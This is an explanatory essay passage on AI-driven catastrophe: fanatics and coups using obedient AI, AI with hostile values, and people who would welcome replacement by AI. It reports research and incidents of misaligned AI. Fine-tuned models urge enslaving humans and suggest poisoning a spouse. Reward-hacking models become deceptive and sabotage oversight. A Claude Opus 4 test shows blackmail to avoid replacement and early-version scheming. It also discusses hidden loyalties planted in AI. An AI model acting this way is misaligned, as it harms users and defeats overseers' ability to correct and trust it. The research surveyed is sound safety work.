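Critics also point to killings backed by states that considered themselves moderate. The United States encouraged an anti-communist purge in Indonesia that killed between 500,000 and a million people in 1965 and 1966. A defender of the theory can reply that Cold War anti-communism was itself fanatical when it treated communists as an evil to destroy by any means, and that may be true of some of the people involved. But if every ideological massacre counts as fanaticism, none could be evidence against the theory. The essay attributes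 less than 3 percent of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to democracies, though any such figure depends on how much blame a foreign backer deserves.

It makes sense to worry about fanatics in particular, but rulers driven by conquest or greed can also kill millions, as they did in the Congo, and obedient AI would serve them just as well.

The essay estimates, mainly from surveys about support for violence, that 500 million to 1 billion people hold fanatical views. It considers only three authoritarian states clearly fanatical (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), which together produce about 0.5 percent of the world's output. Fanatics also handicap themselves by rejecting evidence and driving away allies and scientists. Obedient AI could reduce that handicap by doing the objective thinking for them.

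### Would reflection change a fanatic's mind?

One proposal for making AI safer is to build systems that do what their operators would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The fanaticism essay gives a reason to doubt that this would help. Its example is the leader of a theocracy who obtains a superintelligent AI in 2040, after a career of torture and executions. Accepting the truth would mean admitting that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. He might prefer the AI to spare him this and make the world fit his beliefs. In some versions of the proposal, the AI also considers what people would want if they were more like the person they wish they were, and he may wish to be more devout.

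Many fanatical beliefs rest on factual errors, as Nazi racial theory did, and a fanatic who knew more would have less reason to hold them. The essay accepts that many fanatics can reform, and it cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. But someone whose hatred of a group doesn't depend on factual beliefs could learn every relevant fact and still hate it, and nobody knows how many fanatics are like that.

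The essay concludes that the worst futures may come from intent-aligned AI in fanatical hands rather than from misaligned AI. It argues that fanatics and malevolent people often value other people's suffering for its own sake. In its survey, 11 to 14 percent of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan thought humans should build a hell of endless torment for the wicked if there wasn't one, and answered related questions consistently. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25 percent did.

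These percentages exclude almost two thirds of the 3,082 people surveyed, who didn't meet the inclusion criteria. Agreeing with a strange hypothetical is also very different from acting on it. But one person with such wishes could do enormous harm if an obedient superintelligence carried them out. The essay's conclusion is about how bad the worst outcomes would be, so misaligned AI could still be the more likely cause of extinction.

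### AI-enabled coups

Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak plans or work slowly. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) examines how AI could undermine civilian control of the state. It draws on research into why rulers both need and fear their security forces, since an army strong enough to crush a revolt can also depose the ruler.

AI could replace many of the people who might disobey. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists loyal automated armies and bureaucracies among the ways power could become concentrated, in the extreme case in one person. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three dangers. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone could secretly build a hidden loyalty into systems that later run the army or the government. A few people could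 keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan how to seize power.

The fanaticism essay points out that most fanatical rulers came to power through violent coups or revolutions, as Lenin and Mao did. AI might make a coup possible through clever manipulation, with little bloodshed, which could tempt ambitious people who would never start a civil war.

Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that none of them does is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. Now suppose 100 copies of one AI model replace the officers, and the model has a 5 percent chance of refusing such orders. If all the copies behave alike, the plot has a 95 percent chance of going ahead. The same uniformity could protect a democracy. A model that reliably refused illegal orders would be a stronger safeguard than 100 officers of varying courage, provided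 that nobody could retrain it.

AI would not make a ruler completely independent. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* points out that rulers who use AI come to depend on AI agents and the companies that provide them. Someone who hacked an automated army could also take control of it.

Governments have long guarded against coups by dividing armed force among rival organisations. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that dividing control of AI helps only if no single coalition can block every means of recovery. For example, if three ministries each have an off switch but all three switches run through one cloud company, whoever controls that company can disable them all. No AI-enabled coup has occurred, so all of this work relies on reasoning and on the history of ordinary coups.

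### When rulers no longer need their subjects

The computer scientist David Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", and he regards being needed as the main thing that has kept governments serving their people. Rulers have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines did all the work, policing and fighting, a ruler could lose the whole population without becoming poorer or weaker.

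Being needed has never guaranteed people decent treatment. Slave owners needed their slaves and still abused them, and the Nazis murdered many people who could have worked. Most societies, though, look after people who will never work again. The end of human labour would therefore remove one protection, and people's safety would depend much more on what their rulers valued.

Duvenaud expects that people living on state payments would have to campaign constantly for their share. The resources that keep one human alive might instead support huge numbers of virtual beings that seemed more deserving, so even a government that hated no one could come to see keeping humans alive as wasteful.

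*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance, though it does not create authoritarian practices. Easier surveillance could make a tyranny much harder to end. According to the fanaticism essay, internal protest has never overthrown the most totalitarian regimes. Stalin and Mao held power until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge.

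Advanced technology might prevent a dictatorship from ending through its ruler's death or defeat by a foreign army. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with an obedient AI and the ability to live forever as a digital copy. Even if immortality is never possible, an AI could go on enforcing a ruler's orders after his death. Nuclear weapons already help North Korea deter foreign armies, and AI may give defenders further advantages.

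Permanent tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe on the wide definition, even if everyone survives. Some rulers would also threaten human survival, though those who want everyone dead are the rarest. An indifferent ruler might let people starve once machines had replaced them. A reckless one might start a catastrophic war, or ignore warning signs and lose control of a misaligned AI. Althaus and Baumann think malevolent leaders would be more likely to take such risks, because psychopathy in particular is associated with extreme risk-taking. But a sadistic or vengeful ruler has a reason to keep victims alive.

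### Takeover by people and takeover by AI

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, leans towards the view in its title. It argues that current AI models are nicer, more patient and more honest than people, and that developers can reward good behaviour in AI far more consistently than evolution or society did in humans. It also argues that people are more likely than AI to be sadistic or vengeful and to make disastrous mistakes.

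Even if the average AI has better values than the average person, the AIs that seize power can still be worse than the people who do, because those who seize power are probably worse than average. Suppose human values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. AI values average 1, but their standard deviation is 3, because nobody knows much about what values future systems will have. Any person or AI scoring below −2 seizes power if they can. The average AI that seizes power then scores about −3.6, compared with about −2.4 for the average person who does.

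Forethought replies that seizing power depends more on a lack of respect for rules and other people's freedom than on having bad goals. An AI that took over might therefore still want mostly good things, while people who seized power would probably be unusually narcissistic and callous. Forethought concedes that future AIs may get much more of their training from automated tasks that reward success, which could make them less kind than today's chatbots.

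In a discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, one critic objected that an AI takeover is much more likely to cause extinction. An AI that escaped its makers' control would have unpredictable goals, many of them incompatible with human survival, whereas almost no competent human wants humanity to die out. Another commenter answered that no human has ever had absolute power, and that conquerors have spared people partly because they needed their cooperation. Without that need, Hitler might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity. Conquerors may be merely indifferent to human life, but an AI could also kill people for their resources out of indifference.

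The critic replied that most human desires beyond physical needs involve other people. A ruler who wants to be loved needs other people, as does one who wants everyone to cower. The other commenter expected AI companions to satisfy such desires better than humans could.

The critic's argument is stronger on extinction. Even a ruler who enjoyed the company of machines would probably keep some humans, such as family and friends, and the survivors could one day recover. But a ruler who spared a small court and let machines kill everyone else would still have committed omnicide. For someone who cares most about preventing extreme suffering, human takeover may be worse even if more people survive it.

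A human takeover could also turn into an AI takeover. Plotters who replaced soldiers and officials with machines would have few people left to check what the machines were doing. If the AI was only pretending to be loyal, the plotters would have given it control of an army.

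## AI systems whose own values are set against people

An AI could want to harm people itself, rather than harming them because a tyrant wants it to. Such an AI would keep trying even after the tyrant was gone. Someone could give it these values on purpose, training could produce them as a side effect, or it could learn them from human examples of revenge and cruelty.

### Hostility by design

In April 2023 an anonymous user set up Auto-GPT, a program that let OpenAI's GPT-4 model plan and carry out tasks by itself, and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. The user named it ChaosGPT. It searched the web for the most destructive weapons, picked the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and posted about its plans on Twitter. It had no way of getting a bomb, and nothing came of the project.

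ChaosGPT's goal was only in its instructions. The underlying model would have followed harmless instructions just as readily, so the system was obeying a user who was either hostile or joking. A goal trained into the model itself would be more dangerous, because it wouldn't depend on what the next user asked for. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist at the AI company Cohere, points out in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) that retraining a released model can undo much of its alignment, the work of fitting its behaviour to human values and goals.

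Few people today would want to build an AI system hostile to humanity. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario for omnicide by individuals, more people come to want this because they spend time in realistic simulated worlds, where they compete on leaderboards to commit the most shocking atrocities. Talk of destroying humanity becomes normal, and some of it becomes sincere. The scenario is speculative, but ChaosGPT is a reminder that someone may build a hostile system just to see what it does.

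### Insecure code and hostile answers

The best evidence that hostility could arise by accident comes from an experiment that Jan Betley, of the nonprofit Truthful AI, and his colleagues reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (gave the finished model some further training) on a small set of 6,000 examples, each a request for computer code followed by an answer with a security flaw. The examples didn't label the code as insecure or discuss the relationship between humans and AI.

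The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code. It answered a request for three philosophical thoughts by saying that AI should enslave humans, and when asked for a wish, its wish was to kill the humans who were dangerous to it. It suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband bake him muffins containing antifreeze. Betley's team named the effect emergent misalignment.

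| Model | Further training | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | Almost none |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% on a few selected questions, 5.9% on a larger set |
| GPT-4o | Secure code, with the same requests | None |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code that users requested for teaching | Almost none |
| GPT-4o | Compliance with harmful requests | Far fewer than with insecure code |
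| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Insecure code | Fewer than GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o mini | Insecure code | None, unless the question asked for code |

Open models, whose code and training data are public, also gave misaligned answers after the same training.

The controls narrow down the cause. Training on code was not enough to produce the effect, since secure code didn't. Training on insecure code was not enough either, because the effect went away when the user had an innocent reason to ask for insecure code. The model seems to have learned what sort of assistant would put flaws in someone's program without telling them. It also kept some of its safety training and refused when the researchers asked for a napalm recipe. A model trained to comply with harmful requests would presumably have given the recipe, but it was much less likely to express malice of its own.

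The amount of data mattered too. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment. Betley's team also produced misalignment similar to that from code by training models on lists of numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

Emergent misalignment is a failure of training. Betley's team trained a model to write insecure code, and the model also began to talk about enslaving people, which the team had not trained it to do. But if training left a capable AI with a lasting wish to harm people, the AI could pursue that wish as competently as any other goal.

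The fine-tuned GPT-4o was nothing like that. At least four answers in five were ordinary, and Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, told Quanta Magazine that the models are "not coherent". Suppose that a plot against humanity takes ten steps, and the model chooses the hostile option at each step with an independent probability of 20 percent. It would complete all ten about once in 10 million tries. (The steps would not really be independent, because a model's earlier words influence its later ones, but it would still need far more persistence than anyone has observed in these experiments.)

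Later experiments produced more consistent models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Turner and colleagues in which some fairly small models, after training on bad medical, risky financial or dangerous sports advice, gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time and wrote coherently 99 percent of the time. This weakens the idea that models give hostile answers only because training has damaged them, although writing coherent sentences is much easier than sticking to a goal.

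### Learned villains

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect from bad advice in eight fields, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. Correct advice in the same fields didn't cause it. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, such as telling people never to see a doctor.

Their test had 44 questions. Judging by the percentages they give, about ten were about health, five about power and three about what is wrong with humans. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, or if it promoted illegal or unethical acts. For example, a model trained on bad car advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Such an answer counts as misaligned without being hostile to humanity, so the misalignment scores in this research overstate how often models express a wish to harm people in general.

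To find out what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second neural network that breaks down a model's internal activity into separate patterns, called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject or style. They worked in three steps:

1. They measured how active each of 2.1 million features was on the test questions, before and after the bad training, and kept 1,000 whose activity had risen.
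2. They artificially strengthened each of these in the original GPT-4o, to see which ones made its answers misaligned.
3. They weakened the most effective features in the misaligned models, to see whether the bad answers stopped.

Ten features had strong effects in both directions. The strongest, called the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain. Several others correspond to sarcasm.

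Wang and colleagues' explanation starts with the first stage of training, when a language model learns to predict human writing. To predict what a villain says next, it has to learn what villains are like. If someone later trains it on bad advice, about cars for example, one easy way to make that advice more probable is to strengthen the model's tendency to act like a villain. This also makes other villainous behavior more likely, including behavior that has nothing to do with cars. Some models that write out their reasoning mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona".

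In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified features in four open models that could push the share of misaligned answers as high as 62 percent. To trace where the features probably came from, they searched a million web documents from a training collection for text that activated them, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Other researchers have moved models towards an antisocial personality with as few as 36 items from psychological questionnaires.

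The original model also influences which questions bring out the worst answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on a question before the bad training to partly predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) pursues a similar idea, that the spread may surprise people but still be expected given how the original model represents the data.

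If the persona account is right, a language model is more likely to become hostile by accident than an AI whose goals were drawn at random from all possible goals. Few random goals would involve people at all, but a language model has already learned detailed representations of characters who hate people. It has learned many more of decent people, though, and developers train it to behave like one of them. It is also unclear whether a model that plays a villain has a villain's values. Any harm it did in that role would be just as real, but a role is probably easier to replace than a settled goal.

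### Cheating, and how easily the effect reverses

Developers normally train models by rewarding success on difficult tasks, and models sometimes get the reward by cheating, for example by writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. If this cheating, called reward hacking, made models hostile, hostility could arise in ordinary commercial training, even though developers don't normally train models on antifreeze recipes or insecure code.

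Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. It gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, and the toxic persona feature became more active. Researchers at Anthropic reported a stronger effect in November 2025, and found that they could largely prevent it by telling the model during training that cheating was allowed. This fits the result with insecure code for teaching, where a harmless reason for the behaviour also kept it from spreading.

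Tests that look for hostile talk would miss a model that cheats and deceives without saying anything hostile. But deception can serve almost any goal, so this result doesn't show that the model was hostile to people.

The first studies suggested that emergent misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent. Training on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5 percent, although that model was still more likely to write insecure code.

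Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are more doubtful. They trained the model Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the resulting misalignment, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again after it had recovered. They conclude that both the misalignment and the recovery depend heavily on superficial properties of the data.

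Rao and colleagues used one model and mainly one set of data, so their result doesn't refute Wang and colleagues', but it is a good reason not to rely on a quick fix. A quick fix also helps only if developers know something is wrong. Emergent misalignment is fairly easy to notice because the models answer innocent questions with talk of murder and slavery.

The effect is also hard to measure. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that the rates in most studies depend on a small set of questions, which AI model judges the answers, and the threshold for counting an answer as bad. They tested eight models and 13 sets of training data for eight kinds of bad behaviour, and found that models with similar overall rates can behave very differently. For example, a rate of 20 percent could come from a model that resents humans or from one that gives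 reckless medical advice.

### What models choose when lives are at stake

Another way to look for hostile values is to make a model choose between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 descriptions of possible events and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each event.

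From these choices they worked out a score, or utility, for every outcome. Each utility has an average μ and a variance σ², because models don't always give the same answer. The probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ converts the gap between the two into a probability under a bell curve. If the average for x is 1 higher than for y, and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76 percent of the time. The formula fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, which Mazeika and colleagues take as a sign that values emerge as models grow.

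They then calculated how many lives from one group a model treated as equal to one life from another. They assumed that the utility of saving N people from a group is a ln N + b, and fitted a and b for each group. Suppose a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, while b is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. Saving one Japanese person then has a utility of 2.3. Saving N Americans has the same utility when ln N = 2.3, or N is about 10.

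"Utility Engineering" (2025) reported that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also ranked Chinese lives above American ones and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones. It put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans.

These ratios are not evidence of opposed values, though they would be alarming in anyone who had to hand out medicine. A model that would trade ten Americans for one Japanese person still counts each American's survival as a gain. In the small model, w would be positive for everyone but much larger for some people than for others. Mazeika and colleagues come closer to finding hostility when they report that some AIs are "anti-aligned" with specific individuals. However, larger models tended to be strongly against outcomes that gave an AI coercive power.

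The ratios also depend on the wording. The original questions left out what would happen to the people in the option the model turned down. A critic who reran the experiment got 6.2 American lives per Japanese life with the original wording, but 1.7 when each option also listed who would die. Mazeika has said that the ratios come much closer to one when models reason before they answer.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tests an even simpler change, adding a neutral answer. When GPT-4o rated its preference between countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose the middle for every pair. As Mazeika and colleagues could reply, a model may deny a bias that its forced choices reveal, just as people do. But a forced choice turns even a trivial leaning into a ranking, so it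 can't measure how strong the preference is.

The most important question for safety is whether these preferences affect what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven newer models. The models again gave consistent answers, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted about 94 percent of new choices. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for something the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving lives in a particular country. Other AI models judged the work without knowing what was at stake.

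Work done for a favoured cause won 51.2 percent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since entries written after an appeal to try hard won 76.8 percent of the time. They also did worse work when success would fund something generally harmful, so they weren't ignoring the prize altogether. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent answers to forced choices don't show that a model has goals that motivate it in other tasks. Their test covers only the quality of writing, so a preference might still influence advice or decisions. Even so, it is the best evidence so far against reading the exchange rates as a sign of a hidden agenda.

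### How training might select for spite

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent extreme suffering, worries about AI that would harm people for the sake of harming them. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call this spite, whether the AI wants to frustrate everyone, only those who have wronged it, or only members of some group.

Researchers have described four ways in which training could favour spite. The most straightforward is competition. Suppose two AIs play a game in which one can either take 10 points and leave its rival with 12, or take 8 and leave its rival with 5. If developers keep the AI that scores the most points over many games, they favour the first choice. If they keep whichever AI beats its rival, they favour the second. After enough training of the second kind, an AI might want its rivals to do badly as an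 end in itself, not just as a way to win.

Spite can also benefit an AI by changing how others behave. If other agents can see that an AI would enjoy taking revenge even when doing so badly harms it, they will believe its threats and give in. Training that rewards the AI for winning these concessions would then also reward its taste for revenge.

The third way is imitation. People often retaliate when they have nothing to gain, and an AI that learns to copy them, or to satisfy their preferences, may learn to value retaliation itself. The fourth is a failure to generalise. Suppose a group of AIs learn to punish any betrayal for ever. None of them dares betray another, so the punishment never happens during training, and nothing corrects its excessive harshness. The first betrayal might come after the AIs are in use.

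Macé and colleagues find parallels for most of this in human beings. Few people want to hurt everyone, but the wish to punish wrongdoers is universal, and people often take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence. Some religions have taught that sinners will suffer forever. An AI that learned from people would therefore find many more examples of vengefulness than of general hatred, and would probably be more likely to copy the vengefulness.

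Experiments with language models provide a little support. In *Outraged AI* (2025), a player divides 30 points fairly or unfairly with someone else, and an observer can give up as many as 9 of their own 10 points to reduce the player's earnings to zero. *Outraged AI* concludes that language models in the observer's position let emotion outweigh the loss of their own points. In *neuralFOMO* (2025), a model called Qwen-3-30B began a game by cooperating, but after its opponent made an aggressive move, it gave up four points to lower the opponent's score.

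Neither result is good evidence of spite. An observer who punishes unfairness may be enforcing a rule that most people support, and a player who hits back may be trying to deter the next attack or to win. Some evidence also suggests that models learn a rather flattering picture of people. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compares human ratings of people's motives with ratings by models simulating human respondents, including four Claude models, and its title states the finding. A model could underestimate human malice and still act maliciously itself, but the finding counts against the idea that models absorb cruelty in proportion to how common it is.

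### Testing for spite, and preventing it

*Measurement Research Agenda* (Taylor, Center on Long-Term Risk) sets a high standard for saying that an AI has a preference. The AI must choose actions that it believes will make some outcome more likely, across a wide range of situations, including ones unlike its training. A single hostile answer, or a single game in which the AI accepts a loss to take revenge, falls far short of this standard.

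Taylor proposes comparing several tests of the same trait, checking whether small changes in wording affect the result, and searching for cases where a test gives the wrong answer. A good test must also distinguish spite from useful punishment. For example, a test could let an AI give up points to hurt an agent that had done nothing wrong and would never meet it again, with nobody watching. An AI that wanted only to deter bad behaviour would keep its points.

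Taylor also describes experiments on how spite might spread. Researchers would train a model to act spitefully in simple games, or to help a spiteful user, and then see whether it acted spitefully in other settings. Emergent misalignment makes that plausible. Taylor admits that nobody can yet check whether any of these tests would predict what a much more powerful AI would do in a real conflict.

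Macé and colleagues suggest some inexpensive precautions. Developers could select AIs by their own scores instead of their rank against other AIs, replace some contests in which one side must lose, and remove spiteful behaviour from the human examples that AIs copy. An AI that seemed less vengeful might be easier for others to exploit, but the researchers think this disadvantage is probably small.

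Macé and colleagues work on reducing spite mainly because the benefits could last even if alignment fails. Agents usually try to keep their final goals, so a preference that an AI acquires early may stay with it, even if developers lose control of everything else about it. Developers who can't make an AI care about people might still be able to keep it from wanting people to suffer. To do that, they need to know which early preferences a kind of training will produce and how those preferences will turn into final goals. Nobody can predict either reliably, and Macé and colleagues say they are not confident the approach will succeed.

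The Center on Long-Term Risk writes in its *Model Persona Research Agenda* that if AIs end up misaligned, it would prefer them to be indifferent to people rather than actively malicious. The difference may matter little for human survival, since either kind of AI might kill everyone. But it could matter enormously to people living under such an AI, because an indifferent one would have no reason to keep anyone alive in misery.

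### Do current models have hostile aims?

Commercial chatbots have sometimes sounded hostile without special training by researchers. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions Microsoft's Bing Chat, which briefly threatened users in 2023 and sounded jealous of one user's wife. The threats depended on the conversation, and Microsoft soon brought them under control. This pattern is easier to explain by a badly chosen character than by lasting hostility.

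System cards, the documents that AI companies publish with new models, now report tests for hidden goals. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, reported no sign of systematic hidden goals. But in one test, the model was placed in a fictional scenario where it learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and it often threatened to reveal the affair. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found so much scheming in an early version of the model that it advised Anthropic not to release that version.

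Newer models have since replaced Claude Opus 4, so these results don't show how current ones behave. Under the instrumental convergence thesis, we would expect an AI with almost any goal to use blackmail to keep itself running, even if it bore the engineer no ill will. Only harm that served no other purpose would be evidence that an AI's values are opposed to people's, and none of the studies described here has found a deployed model that consistently seeks such harm.

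Most writers on AI risk likewise expect indifference rather than hatred. Redwood Research, for example, roughly guessed that only a small part of the extinction risk from misaligned AI comes from an active wish to kill. The work on personas is a reason to take that part more seriously than those writers usually have, because it describes how a model could become hostile without anyone intending it.

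A lack of evidence for hostile values is also less reassuring in more capable systems. The fine-tuned GPT-4o rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100 when asked. An AI that planned well and wanted to harm people would have good reason to give itself a higher score.

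## People who would welcome replacement by AI

An AI would not have to fight people for control of the world if they handed it over willingly. Successionists would accept or welcome AI replacing humanity. Some argue that AI minds would be worth more than human ones, and others that AI would carry on something human. Many also argue that replacement is inevitable, but believing that doesn't by itself make someone a successionist, because a person can expect replacement and dread it.

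"Succession" can mean either that AI makes the decisions while people go on living or that no people are left, so a good argument for giving up control may do little to justify extinction.

### Mind children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the idea its modern form in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He complains there that much of what people learn dies with them, even though their genes usually survive. Intelligent machines could solve this by passing culture on without human bodies. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) expected these machines to design still smarter offspring. But he found it disappointing to think of "our artificial progeny" upstaging us, and hoped that people could join in by transferring their minds to machines.

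In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) predicted that robots able to reason like humans would appear between 2030 and 2040. He wrote that humanity would then have produced "a worthy successor" or turned itself into something new, depending on one's point of view.

The best-known argument that succession is inevitable comes from Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. He set it out in September 2025 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

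1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

Sutton argues in four steps that power will pass to AI or to humans who have augmented themselves with it. The first step describes the world as it is now, but governments might learn to cooperate if they were frightened enough. The last step does not specify what happens to the agents who lose power. Patel accepted all four steps but still wanted to give AI good values, as parents do with their children. He compared Sutton's openness to change to supporting "change" in tsarist Russia without asking what kind.

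Sutton also thinks people should feel good about succession. He calls designed intelligence the fourth great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life. He told Patel that people can choose to see AIs as offspring and take pride in them. He also warned against the "entitlement" of thinking that things should always go well for humans because they were here first. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as accepting that AIs might "displace us from existence".

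In the interview with Patel, Sutton said that any change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that succession is inevitable, because if it will happen whatever people choose, those who object cannot refuse it.

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, has adopted the phrase "worthy successor" and set conditions for it. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes him defining it as an entity with more capability, intelligence and ability to survive than all of humanity, and "(subsequently) moral value" too. The word "subsequently" suggests that greater moral value follows from greater powers. That is doubtful, since a brilliant and long-lived tyrant is not worth more than his victims. Faggella also cares whether the successor is conscious, meaning that it has its own experiences. The title of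 his interview with the British cosmologist Martin Rees, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, suggests that Rees does too.

### The New York symposium

In September 2025, Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes the event. To attend, the Vox reporter had to agree to name only the keynote speakers.

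Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. He said that if AI could carry the flame much further, and experience forms of bliss that people can't imagine, perhaps people should let it. The audience applauded loudly.

The people there wanted different futures. Transhumanists hoped to keep some version of humanity going through longer lives, better brains and eventually mind uploading. Posthumanists wanted descendants that would no longer be human. A biologist proposed that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, and said that only a select group of people would survive. A researcher from a major AI company was content for no humans to survive, reasoning that the human spirit would in some sense live on in AI that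 had learned from human writing.

Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreed with nearly all of this. He wanted AI to remain a tool that helps people flourish. Faggella called him brave and told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

Vox reports that the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy. But people who attend a symposium don't necessarily share the organiser's views, as Carson's presence shows.

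### Would greater value justify replacement?

The most careful defence of replacement is by the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). It runs roughly as follows:

1. The value of a life does not depend on its species or on what its body is made of.
2. AIs could have much better lives than humans.
3. Resources are limited, and they would do more good if they supported AIs.
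4. People should greatly improve the lives of future generations when the cost to themselves is comparatively small, even if this changes who will exist.
5. So once such AIs are possible, humanity should let itself die out and leave its resources to them.

Shiller proposes that people have artificial children instead of biological ones, or that each generation be much smaller than the last. Shiller calls this "the good and decent thing" to do, but leaves open whether it is a duty. The proposal would not force replacement on anyone, stop anyone from having children, or ask anyone to commit suicide.

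The first step in the case for replacement is the strongest. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that AIs could exist with no morally relevant difference from humans, and that such AIs would deserve similar moral consideration. Being made of silicon seems a poor reason by itself to deny them that. But equal consideration protects humans as much as AIs, and it gives neither a reason to disappear for the other's sake.

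The second step depends on AI being conscious, which Shiller assumes, sketching a defence only in a footnote. If artificial neurons can do everything that real neurons do, a machine made of them could act as people do. Similar behaviour with similar causes is evidence of similar experience, which is why most people believe that dogs feel pain. This reasoning is stronger for a machine that copies the structure of a brain than for a chatbot that has learned to write about joy from people who felt it.

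If AI isn't conscious, a galaxy full of it might contain no happiness. Suppose a human future is worth 1 unit, an AI future is worth 10 if AI is conscious and nothing if it isn't, and there is a 20 percent chance that it is. Replacing humanity now is then worth 2 units on average. Someone who cared only about the average would go ahead, despite an 80 percent chance of ending all human experience and creating nothing of value in its place.

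Now suppose that people could first find out whether AI is conscious, but that doing so would reduce the future's value by 1 percent. They would hand over the world only if AI was conscious, so waiting is worth 0.99 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1), or about 2.8 units. On these numbers, even a committed successionist should wait. Nobody yet has a reliable test for consciousness in machines, so the wait could be long.

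Shiller also assumes that developers could fairly easily avoid giving AIs human vices such as cruelty and bias. The experiments on emergent misalignment make this look optimistic. Another objection is that a perfect life would be shallow, since people value overcoming difficulties. Shiller reasonably replies that designers could give AIs limits and obstacles too.

The third step is much less convincing if AI can leave the Earth. Redwood Research estimated that sparing humanity would then require AI to give up only a tiny share of the resources it could reach. Nearly all of the extra value that successionists hope for could therefore exist alongside human beings, and the two would compete for much only on a crowded Earth.

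Shiller supports the fourth step by starting from a more familiar duty. Most people agree that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by leaving future generations a ruined climate. This seems wrong even though the people living in that climate would not have existed under different policies. Shiller argues that there is no clear line between making the future worse and failing to make it better, so we should also accept a duty to improve it.

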